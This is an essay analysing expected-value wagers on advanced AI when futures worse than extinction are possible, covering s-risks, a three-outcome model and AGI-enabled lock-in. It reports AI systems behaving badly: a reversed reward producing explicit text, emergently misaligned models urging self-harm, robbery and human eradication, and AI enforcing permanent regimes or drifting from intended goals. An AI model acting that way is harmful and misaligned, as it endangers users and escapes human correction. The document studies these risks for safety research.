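# Decision-Theoretic Wagers on Advanced AI When the Bad Outcome May Be Worse Than Extinction

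## A choice with three kinds of outcome

A decision-theoretic wager is an argument that an action is right because so much is at stake, even if the decisive outcome is unlikely. Wagers on advanced AI concern decisions that could settle the long-term future when nobody knows how it will turn out. These include whether to build AI systems powerful enough to take control of the future, how soon to build them, and which of their dangers to work on first.

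Most decision-theoretic wagers on advanced AI compare two outcomes, in which either AI goes well and the future is very good, or it goes badly and humanity dies out. If these are the only outcomes, anything that makes extinction less likely is an improvement, and the only open question is what must be given up to achieve it. This no longer follows if AI could also lead to a future so full of suffering, or so firmly stuck in a bad state, that a world with no one in it would have been better. An action that prevents extinction then raises the chance of both that future and a good one, and whether it is worth taking depends on how likely the worst outcome is and how bad it would be.

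The idea of treating such futures as a risk in their own right comes largely from the writer Brian Tomasik. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), he described several ways in which a spread into space could multiply suffering, and put the probability that it would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70%. That figure includes futures with somewhat more suffering and vastly more happiness, so it is not an estimate of the probability that the future will be worse than extinction. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor then gave the concern its usual form in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They distinguished "suffering risks", or s-risks, from existential risks, and credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term.

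### Extinction, existential risk and s-risk

Comparing the three outcomes requires a zero point. The extinction baseline is the convention that a future in which no one exists has value zero. Futures better than this have positive total value, and worse-than-extinction outcomes have negative total value.

The future could still contain sentient beings even if every human died. Tomasik considers an AI with a pointless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and argues that it would still do science, experiment on sentient creatures and perhaps run programs that suffer. An AI takeover with no human survivors could therefore count as extinction or as something worse, depending on what the AI did next.

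Setting the value of extinction at zero also ignores the chance that aliens colonise space later. In one calculation, Tomasik assigns a value of −1 to colonisation by aliens and −0.5 to colonisation under human values, because he expects humans to be somewhat more compassionate. He allows a 50% chance that forces without compassion, such as a rogue AI, take over the colonisation that starts from Earth, which would also have a value of −1. Colonisation from Earth is then worth −0.75 on average. If humanity dies out or never colonises space, the value is −P, where P is the probability that aliens colonise it later, so colonisation from Earth is better only if P exceeds 0.75. Tomasik finds a probability that high hard to defend.

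Existential risk is a wider category than the risk of extinction. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. He called a risk "terminal" if it kills its victims or irreversibly cripples their prospects, and his examples for a single person include life in prison as well as death. His later definition, in *Existential Risk* (2013), covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential for a desirable future. The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe.

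An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. Daniel (2017) originally used much the same wording in *S-risks*, a talk that introduced the concept to newcomers. The published version now refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the suffering one should expect in the future anyway. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, records the change and prefers the newer wording. But if enough suffering is expected in the future, an event could cause far more suffering than all of Earth's history and still not qualify under the newer wording. The older wording is easier to apply because it doesn't require a forecast of future suffering.

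Existential risks and s-risks overlap, but neither category contains the other. Extinction that leaves nobody behind is an existential catastrophe but involves no astronomical suffering. A permanent future in which vast numbers of beings live in misery, with little good to offset it, is both. The Center on Long-Term Risk also gives an example that is only an s-risk, in which an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The happy beings still outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one. If the lives are of similar intensity, this future is worse than extinction only for someone who gives one unhappy life more weight than ten billion happy ones. The subtitle of Daniel's talk, which presents s-risks as the worst existential risks, therefore oversimplifies. Some s-risks leave the future good on balance, and the wager depends on the futures whose total value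 is below zero.

### From Pascal's table to the AI wager

The standard tool for choosing under uncertainty is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate it with a coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Taking the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × $10) + (0.5 × −$1) = $4.50 and declining it has an expected value of $0, so under this rule one should take the bet.

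Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, applied this kind of reasoning to belief in God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets out his choice as follows, with f₁, f₂ and f₃ standing for any finite numbers:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has an expected value of (∞ × p) + f₁(1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero. Wagering against God has a finite expected value. The infinite payoff therefore determines the choice, whatever finite values the other three payoffs take.

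One of those other three is damnation, which some commentators value at minus infinity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* has a table with infinite punishment for disbelief. But Pascal wrote that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect, which supports treating damnation as a finite loss. The standard version of the argument therefore depends on the infinite reward of heaven and hardly at all on the punishment of hell.

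Like Pascal's wager, the AI wager has an outcome whose value dominates the calculation, but that outcome may be the bad one. The AI wager also uses finite values instead of infinite ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an option with some chance of infinite value and some chance of infinite disvalue has an expected value of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. A person who assigned infinite values to both the best and worst AI outcomes therefore could not compare the options. Finite values avoid this problem and can still outweigh everything else in the calculation. Hájek and Jackson observe that Pascal's audience is finite, so some member of it assigns the smallest positive probability to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward will persuade even that person.

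The AI wager also does not need tiny probabilities. Pascal wanted an argument that worked for any probability above zero, but a wager that rests on tiny chances of enormous stakes has its own problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the chance of astronomical suffering is not tiny. Each route to it may be improbable, but there are many routes, and the probability that at least one of them occurs may be fairly high. The argument does not include an estimate of that probability.

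Leben, in *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), shows what happens to an AI wager that keeps the infinities. He starts from the thought that the destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss, so that any plausible chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. Then he adds a second catastrophe, in which humanity dies out because it never built an AI that could have saved it. If both are plausible, he argues, the two infinite losses cancel, and the finite benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease, settle the choice in favour of building it. (Hájek and Jackson cite the article as a case against AI, which fits only its first half.)

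The cancellation doesn't work as stated. Adding a finite benefit to an infinite loss leaves the same infinite loss, so the benefits cannot break the tie. Defenders of Pascal have proposed breaking such ties by probability, but that requires asking which catastrophe is more likely, the question the cancellation was supposed to make unnecessary. If the values are finite, the probabilities matter from the start. Leben's table also contains no outcome worse than extinction.

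### The three-outcome model

The simplest finite model gives the good future a value of +1, extinction 0 and the bad future −b. The badness ratio, b, is the bad future's distance below zero divided by the good future's distance above it. Let s be the probability that extinction does not happen. The good share, g, is the probability that a future is good, given that it is either good or worse than extinction.

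| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | s × g | +1 |
| Extinction | 1 − s | 0 |
| Worse than extinction | s × (1 − g) | −b |

Multiplying across and adding down gives

expected value = s[g − (1 − g)b].

Now take an action that moves probability d from extinction to survival and leaves g and b alone. It changes expected value by

d[g − (1 − g)b],

which is positive only if b is less than g/(1 − g). That fraction is just the odds of a good future against a bad one. The size of d affects how much the action matters and never whether it helps or harms, so a project that halves the risk of extinction and a project that trims it by a millionth face the same test.

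Let g = 0.99 and d = 0.01. Good futures are then 99 times as likely as bad ones, so the break-even value of b is 99. At b = 50, the change in expected value is 0.01 × (0.99 − 0.50) = +0.0049. At b = 150, it is 0.01 × (0.99 − 1.50) = −0.0051. These inputs are invented to show the change in sign and are not estimates. Under this rule, a person can be 99% confident that a surviving civilisation will have a good future and still find that preventing extinction lowers expected value.

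The second result depends on two guessed numbers and on the assumption that expected value is the right rule, so it would be a mistake to read it as advice to let extinction happen. Although the Center on Long-Term Risk takes the possibility of outcomes worse than extinction more seriously than most, it recommends cooperating with people who work to prevent extinction. It also mentions uncertainty about one's own moral views as a reason to welcome some efforts to keep humanity's options open.

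In the same organisation's wording of the break-even condition, efforts against extinction are positive by a person's own values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering exceeds that person's "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness needed to make up for a given amount of suffering. In the three-outcome model, b combines a factual guess with a moral weight. Suppose the bad future contains twice as much suffering as the good one contains happiness. Someone who counts a unit of suffering as heavily as 30 units of happiness gets b = 60, and someone who counts it as heavily as 60 gets b = 120. If g is 0.99, preventing extinction is an improvement by the first person's values but not by the second's, even though they agree on every fact about the future.

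The model crudely reduces a whole range of futures to two points, +1 and −b. Many futures would contain both great happiness and great suffering, and the model places each on one side or the other according to its total. The two values are best read as averages over the futures on each side.

### What an action can change

An action can change the chance of survival (s), the good share (g), or how bad the bad future is (b). Raising s may increase or decrease expected value, but raising g or lowering b increases it whatever the value of b. Raising g by a small amount e adds s × e × (1 + b), because it moves probability from an outcome worth −b to one worth +1. Lowering b by e adds s × (1 − g) × e.

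The effects also differ greatly in size. Keep g at 0.99 and b at 50, and let s be 0.9, again only for illustration. Raising the chance of survival by one thousandth adds 0.00049, while raising the good share by one thousandth adds 0.0459, over ninety times as much. At b = 150, the first change subtracts 0.00051 and the second adds 0.1359. This difference explains why Tomasik, who doubts that colonising space would be good, advises people to put more effort into making a spacefaring future humane, if it happens, than into making sure it happens. It doesn't show that work on the good share is the better use of effort, since a thousandth of g may be far harder to shift than a thousandth of s.

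The levers also interact. At b = 150 and g = 0.99, preventing extinction counts as a loss. If other work raises g to 0.995, good futures become 199 times as likely as bad ones, and preventing extinction counts as a gain.

Real projects seldom affect only the chance of survival or only the quality of what follows. Measures that make the world more stable plausibly improve both, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, and some work on AI safety may reduce the chance of both extinction and large-scale suffering. Disaster shelters may be different, because they make it more likely that someone survives a catastrophe, but a civilisation rebuilt from the survivors might have worse values and more dangerous arms races than the present one. Then the g in the formula has to be the good share among the futures the action adds, which may be lower than the average. If g were 0.97 for the futures that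 shelters make possible, the break-even value of b would fall from 99 to about 32, and at b = 50 the same shift of 0.01 that was worth +0.0049 would be worth −0.0053.

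## How an AI future could become worse than extinction

The good share, g, depends on how a surviving world could go badly wrong and how likely that is. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorted the possibilities by cause. Agential s-risks arise when someone intends the suffering, incidental s-risks when suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and natural s-risks when suffering occurs without any powerful agent's involvement. Baumann offers his scenarios as informed guesses. He warns that together they may make up only a small fraction of the danger, because people today may be no better at foreseeing the main sources of future suffering than medieval scholars were at foreseeing the atomic bomb.

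For the wager, only the routes that leave a future's total value below zero count.

### Cruelty, hatred and revenge

The agential route starts from motives that already exist. Some people enjoy inflicting pain, some hate those of another religion or ethnic group, and many penal systems have used extraordinarily cruel punishments. Laws, social pressure and the limits of any one person's reach contain much of this harm, but it could grow enormously if people or AIs escaped those checks and had the technology to harm far more victims. Baumann considers narcissism, psychopathy and sadism in powerful individuals a key factor, and cites Hitler and Stalin as examples. War makes such harm more likely because it feeds hatred and the desire for revenge, and because one side may threaten terrible outcomes to make the other yield.

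A tyranny over the present human population would not count as an s-risk by Baumann's standard, which requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. It could still be worse than extinction if the lives in it were bad enough. But the badness ratio, b, compares the bad future with a good one that might contain vastly more people, so b would be tiny for a miserable future confined to Earth. A large b requires very many victims, and most accounts of how there could be so many involve digital minds or space settlement.

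### Suffering as a by-product

Baumann's main example of incidental suffering is factory farming. Hardly anyone wants farm animals to suffer, but the cheapest way to meet the demand for animal products makes them miserable. The people responsible either don't care or would prefer an alternative but are unwilling to pay for it.

An AI future could also be worse than extinction if it contained many suffering digital minds, meaning computer programs that have experiences. Animals evolved to feel pain, which suggests that learning may work better with negative signals as well as positive ones. An economy that runs on artificial learners could therefore contain a great deal of suffering if they feel the negative signals as pain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a form of digital slavery in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work under terrible conditions.

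Simulations could have a similar effect. An advanced AI might simulate people to study human psychology or to predict what other agents will do, and a sufficiently detailed simulation might contain someone who suffers. Baumann also considers entertainment, since people have long enjoyed violent spectacles such as gladiator fights and public executions. Today's violent video games are harmless only because the characters feel nothing.

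Animal suffering could also spread if settlers made other planets habitable and stocked them with wildlife that faced hunger, disease and predators. This route assumes that settlers would want living ecosystems and that wild animals' lives contain more suffering than good. Baumann classes it as incidental because people would have caused it. His natural category covers cases such as wild animals on planets untouched by civilisation. He finds these less worrying, since nobody has observed alien life and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. They also matter less to the wager, because suffering that happens whether or not humanity survives is no argument against survival, and is a small argument for it if the survivors could relieve that suffering.

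Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, distinguish the risk that people misuse AI from the risk that it escapes control with the wrong goals. They are particularly concerned about an AI that nobody controls but that faithfully follows present-day values, including their blind spots. Such an AI might extend something like factory farming to many planets without any technical failure. Making AI pursue what people want therefore doesn't remove the risk of incidental suffering, because people may ignore suffering caused by what they want.

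### Whether digital minds can suffer

Digital labour, simulations and sentient entertainment could add to the suffering only if computer programs can suffer. Nobody has settled whether they can, and Grey and Segerie make their scenarios conditional on it. If programs can't suffer, the only victims would be people and animals with biological bodies, which take far more resources to support, so the possible scale of the suffering would be much smaller.

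Whether programs can have experiences also affects how good the best futures could be, since many visions of a very good future rely on enormous numbers of happy digital minds. If programs have no experiences, the best futures are less good and the worst are less bad, so b could move in either direction.

Digital workers might not suffer even if digital minds can. A designer who could get the same work from a contented program at no extra cost would have no economic reason to run a miserable one. The economic route therefore also assumes that suffering is useful or that avoiding it costs something. Baumann's point about negative signals makes this plausible, but a signal that discourages an action need not be painful.

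### Near misses

An AI that is indifferent to people, such as one that wants only paperclips, has no reason to keep suffering beings for their own sake. But an AI that cares about almost the right things has a reason to fill the future with minds, and it could make them miserable if it is wrong about what is good for them. Tomasik makes this argument in an undated essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, and calls this kind of failure a near miss.

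Tomasik gives two examples. In SignFlip, a toy case that he hopes is unrealistic, an AI contains a perfect representation of human values as a function V, which assigns higher numbers to better futures. Its designers tell it to maximise V, but an error inserts a minus sign and it maximises −V. The AI therefore pursues the future humans would consider worst and spreads it through every galaxy it can reach. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy beings as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates beings with severe mental illnesses. Tomasik expects the density of suffering to be vastly lower than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't aiming at suffering.

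Small errors sometimes reverse the effect of human instructions. In 2016 John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, received an email that appeared to come from Google and warned him about hackers. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was genuine. The man who replied called it "legitimate" and told Podesta to change his password, which gave the attackers access to the account. He said later that he had meant to type "illegitimate". Tomasik points out that a completely garbled reply would have done no harm.

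Tomasik acknowledges that error-correcting memory, routine checks and separate teams working on the same specification could catch a simple sign error. The argument is stronger if it relies on subtler mistakes of the same kind, which these safeguards might miss.

Near misses are an awkward problem for people who want AI to care about suffering. In SignFlip, the more completely V describes what people care about, the worse the outcome becomes. If its designers have taught the AI that insects matter, it will torment insects as well. Tomasik illustrates the problem with a rough calculation. Let 1 be the greatest amount of suffering that could exist, and suppose that the future would contain 10⁻⁶ by default. An AI that opposes suffering can then remove at most 10⁻⁶, but if its goal flips it adds almost 1. If p is the probability of a flip, the expected reduction in suffering is at most

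(1 − p) × 10⁻⁶ − p × (1 − 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁶ − p,

which is negative if p is greater than one in a million.

Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and the figure of 10⁻⁶ is only illustrative. The calculation also omits the happiness that an AI with the right values could create in enormous quantities. He suspects that wider concern for suffering does good overall, partly because it leads more people to study problems like this one. He is less sure about trying to write that concern into an AI.

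The risk of a near miss also depends on the amount of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Without any, nobody is aiming AI at human values, so it can't narrowly miss them, while perfect research would make it hit them exactly. The risk is highest somewhere in between. More research could therefore raise or lower it, depending on whether humanity has passed that point, which Tomasik leaves open.

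He also does not think it obvious that near-miss AIs would cause more suffering overall than indifferent ones, whose goals would not discourage painful experiments or simulations. A near-miss AI might have absorbed enough of human values to avoid causing the worst agony. It might also misunderstand sentience and so create far fewer beings that can suffer.

### A reversed reward in 2019

Researchers at OpenAI once accidentally reversed the reward while training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone (Ziegler et al., 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*). Human labellers read a passage with four possible continuations and chose the best. A separate reward model learned to predict their choices. The language model then learned to write text that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from natural language.

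A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Together the two reversals pushed the model towards negative text while keeping it close to natural language. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit content as strongly negative, even if its tone was cheerful. With the reward reversed, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit content, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to halt a training run, much as workers at Toyota can stop a production line.

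Ziegler and colleagues described the output as "maximally bad", and in this respect the accident resembles SignFlip. The labelling instructions specified what people least wanted, and the reversed reward made that the target. But the result was obscene text that any reader could recognise as a mistake, and the system could not resist correction. The accident is evidence that a reversed goal can produce coherent bad behaviour, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how often such an error would survive testing in a powerful AI, or whether that AI would create suffering.

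### Emergent misalignment

More recent experiments have produced broadly harmful behaviour without a coding error. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the examples as 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. A model trained on secure code didn't behave this way.

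The reported rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions selected for showing interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers. In the models' internal activity, they found a pattern associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment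 in the affected models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns in four models with publicly available weights. Strengthening individual patterns produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

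This gives some support to one premise of the near-miss argument. A system that learns people's values from their writing also learns what they consider evil, and a narrow change in training can move its behaviour towards the latter.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, came closer to reproducing a sign flip. They fine-tuned reward models, the kind of system that guided training in the 2019 experiment, on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions. Each pair had one sound answer and one harmful answer, and the researchers labeled the harmful one as better. Before this training, one of the models never preferred the harmful answer in their tests of advice. Afterwards, it preferred harmful advice in seven other subjects 86.0% of the time if it had trained on medical pairs and 97.3% if it had trained on financial ones. Its overall score on a standard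 benchmark fell by only about five points, so a routine quality check might not have revealed the reversal.

The change carried over much less to open-ended questions, where the same models preferred the harmful answer 16.9% and 36.9% of the time. On a question about what the AI would do as ruler of the world, which is closer to the concern about s-risks, the rates were 1% and 18%.

There are other reasons for caution. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the original result in GPT-4o but found a consistent effect in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned about the intended task. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to eliminate the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.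 *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as considerably more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. When the lengths were matched, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

The effect can still be large where it occurs. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models trained on medical, financial and sports data, each tested on 168 prompts outside its training subject.

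These rates measure how often a model writes something harmful in response to a prompt, not the probability of an s-risk. A harmful answer doesn't show that the model has a lasting goal or could act on one. Even an AI that did want to eradicate humanity would threaten extinction, which is a different outcome from keeping people alive to suffer. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates could behave in very different ways. They recommend measuring eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, but none of the eight is a persistent aim of creating suffering.

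### Published estimates of the probability

Published judgements of how likely s-risks are differ widely, and several come without a number. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argued that s-risks are comparable in severity and probability to the risk of extinction. In its 2022 profile of the problem, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours guessed that s-risks are very unlikely, and much less likely than human extinction, but added that this is hard to know because the subject is so neglected. It estimated that fewer than 50 people in the world were working explicitly on reducing s-risks. Baumann sets likelihood aside in his typology because it is uncertain.

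Tomasik based his 70% figure for the spread into space on his own judgement, and none of these figures is an estimate of g.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose extinction has a 10% probability, every s-risk is worse than extinction, and every other future without extinction is good. If s-risks are as likely as extinction, good futures have a probability of 80% and bad ones 10%, so preventing extinction raises expected value only if b is below 8. If s-risks are a hundred times less likely than extinction, good futures have a probability of 89.9% and bad ones 0.1%, and the threshold rises to 899.

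### How common bad intentions are

Because there is so little agreement on numbers, much depends on a general argument about motives. Many people try to make themselves and others happy, while very few want suffering for its own sake. As technology gives agents more control over the future, the future should increasingly resemble what they want. Agents who want good outcomes are far more common than agents who want bad ones, so on this argument very good futures should be far more likely than very bad ones. Baumann shares part of the premise, since he hopes that sadism will be quite rare among future agents.

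The main reply is that most suffering so far has been a by-product, as in factory farming, which greater control over nature has so far made cheaper and more widespread. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* adds that past societies did not recognize their own atrocities, and that extreme suffering exists today alongside great abundance. On this view, it would be suspicious if atrocities had been constant throughout history and then ended just as the present generation came along.

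The reply weakens the argument without reversing it. Counting good and bad intentions is a poor guide to g if people with good intentions routinely cause suffering that they don't notice or won't make sacrifices to avoid. Near misses are another way good intentions can fail. But technology may make it easier to get the same benefits without suffering, and then even a slight preference for avoiding suffering could be enough to prevent it. Whether that happens depends on how much future agents care about beings who have no power over them, and the historical evidence on that is mixed.

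Malicious agents may matter disproportionately even if they are rare, because suffering that someone creates on purpose is likely to be more intense than suffering that arises by accident. Suppose that, among futures in which humanity survives, one with large-scale suffering as a by-product has a probability of 5% and a value of −2, while a deliberately cruel one has a probability of 0.1% and a value of −1,000. The first lowers expected value by 0.1. The second lowers it by 1, ten times as much, although it is fifty times less likely. If the cruel future had a probability of one in a million, it would lower expected value by only 0.001.

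## Futures that cannot be escaped, and the value of keeping options open

A future's total value depends on how long it lasts and how good or bad life in it is. Suppose a good future and a bad one have the same population, and a year of the bad one is ten times as bad as a year of the good one is good. If both last a billion years, the badness ratio, b, is 10. If the bad one collapses after a thousand years and nothing follows it, b is only 0.00001. Even extreme cruelty that ends that soon barely affects the wager, unless it has vastly more victims than the good future has inhabitants.

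A large b therefore usually requires a trapped future, a bad state of the world that those living in it can neither fix nor leave. Lock-in, in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent, can create such a future. It can also preserve good arrangements, such as basic rights, so permanence is harmful only if what lasts is bad.

### How AI could make a bad state permanent

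Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them. Dictators also aged and died, and foreign armies sometimes overthrew them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these sources of change. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The philosopher William MacAskill develops their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

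With AGI, rulers would no longer need their people's cooperation. Some coups succeed because the army or the security services launch them or decline to stop them, but a ruler whose forces were loyal AI systems would not face that danger. The regime might also survive the ruler's death. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Ordinary citizens might not object, because a regime that could design new people and AIs could also choose what those people and AIs want. MacAskill thinks such a population is much more likely than one that secretly hates its rulers. But people who approve of their rulers may also be content, so the future could be permanent without being worse than extinction. It would be worse only if they suffered despite their approval,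 or if the regime had other victims.

Software can also preserve a regime's goals almost without error. If a computer stores a piece of data three times, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption, the majority will be wrong only about three times in a million. Further copies reduce the error rate exponentially, and copies in distant places protect against local disasters. An institution could even store an entire AI mind that understands its founding rules. Officials could restart that mind to judge a new case, whereas nobody can ask the Bible's writers about problems they never considered.

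However, an AI that works in the world must keep learning, and learning could change its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting systems often to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise those that have learned more, and settling doubtful cases by majority vote. A regime that feared change enough could also forbid philosophical inquiry or stop technological progress.

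The same systems could enforce the rules. In MacAskill's version, a dominant power trains an AGI to uphold a constitution and designs every military and police robot to obey it. Surveillance might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival institution or leaving for uninhabited parts of space. The last restriction would block emigration, which has often let people escape governments they couldn't change.

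Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and one country might reach a similar position by seizing the solar system's resources first. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* mentions a billion times more energy than Earth receives from sunlight, enough to turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent material one. Many regimes could also each keep their territory indefinitely if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, and nobody could then rescue the victims of the worst one.

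### Whether such regimes would decay

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an AGI-based institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it. They leave open how likely anyone is to create one. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction, but this includes both good and bad lock-ins.

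History is the main evidence on the other side. Many rulers have tried to make their power permanent, and none has succeeded. Removing one cause of collapse may not help them much, because others remain. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

Permanent rule also requires AI systems that reliably keep the goals their makers intended. Nobody yet knows how to build these, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that they can't rule out every source of drift. The experiments on emergent misalignment, where narrow training had broad effects, give some empirical reason to worry about drift. A regime with untouched backups might detect and reverse such a change. If nobody finds any way to make AI systems keep their intended goals, the likely result is rule by systems whose goals nobody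 chose, rather than ordinary human politics.

Stability may also conflict with growth. A regime that halted all progress could plausibly keep its values for millions of years on Earth, but it might never develop the means to leave before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. Like any bad future confined to Earth, it would have a very small b. A regime that expands into space could have a large b, but it must let its systems keep learning and may encounter aliens stronger than itself. Lock-in on Earth is therefore easier to achieve than lock-in that spreads through space, but matters less to the wager.

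MacAskill's reply to the historical evidence is that rulers could start with imperfect stability and extend it. They could use ten years of secure power to obtain another twenty, and use those to obtain another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In an invented example, a regime with a constant 10% chance of collapse each decade has less than one chance in 30,000 of lasting a thousand years. If the chance of collapse is instead 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty and 2.5% in the next forty, and continues to halve as the periods double, the chance that the regime ever collapses is only about 19%. Past regimes could not keep lowering their risk of collapse like this, so their record is weak evidence about regimes that can.

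The collapse of one bad regime doesn't guarantee a better successor. If civilisation has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will eventually enter one, however many unstable regimes come first.

### The option-value argument

Extinction is the clearest case of a permanent outcome. If humanity survives, people can learn more and correct their mistakes. The option-value argument therefore concludes that anyone unsure whether humanity's future will be good should keep humanity alive and leave the decision to better-informed descendants.

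The underlying idea comes from economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain. They showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Suppose a dam would be worth 6, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. Building now yields 6, and never building yields 5 on average. An owner who can first learn the valley's worth will preserve it if it is worth 10 and build if it is worth nothing, which yields 8 on average. Waiting is better than building now if the delay reduces that average by less than 2.

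In the argument about survival, extinction takes the place of the dam. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, applied this reasoning to whether humanity should settle space. They expected nearly all the future's value or disvalue to come from settled space, so future people with more moral and factual knowledge could avoid most of the potential harm by choosing not to settle it. But they concluded that this option is worth little, and their support for preventing extinction rests mainly on other arguments.

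The owner of the valley expects to make the later decision herself and to want roughly what she wants now, whereas someone who argues for keeping humanity's options open is leaving the decision to strangers.

### Adding repair to the model

The three-outcome model can include the possibility of correction. Let e be the chance that survivors notice and repair a bad future, returning its value to zero. The expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, is then

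g − (1 − g)(1 − e)b,

where g is still the good share. This is positive only if e exceeds 1 − g/[(1 − g)b].

The values used here are illustrative, not estimates. If g is 0.9 and b is 20, survival without any chance of repair has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. With a chance of repair, the expected value is 0.9 − 2(1 − e), which is positive only if e exceeds 0.55. That threshold rises to 0.82 at b = 50 and 0.955 at b = 200.

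A repaired civilisation might flourish, which would give it a value above zero. This makes little difference when b is large. Even if repair raised the value of the bad future to +1, e would still have to exceed 0.52. A delay in repair matters more, because repair can't undo suffering that has already happened. If a fifth of the harm occurs before the repair, e must exceed 0.69.

Efforts to prevent extinction can also lower e. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut this extinction risk from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without the government has a value of 1, refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it gives 0.95. The repair model can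 produce a larger loss. With g at 0.9 and b at 20, if the government raised the chance of survival from 0.99 to 1 but reduced e from 0.7 to 0.6, expected value would fall from about 0.30 to 0.10. The option-value argument therefore supports a measure against extinction only if the measure leaves survivors reasonably free to change course.

### When nobody would use the option

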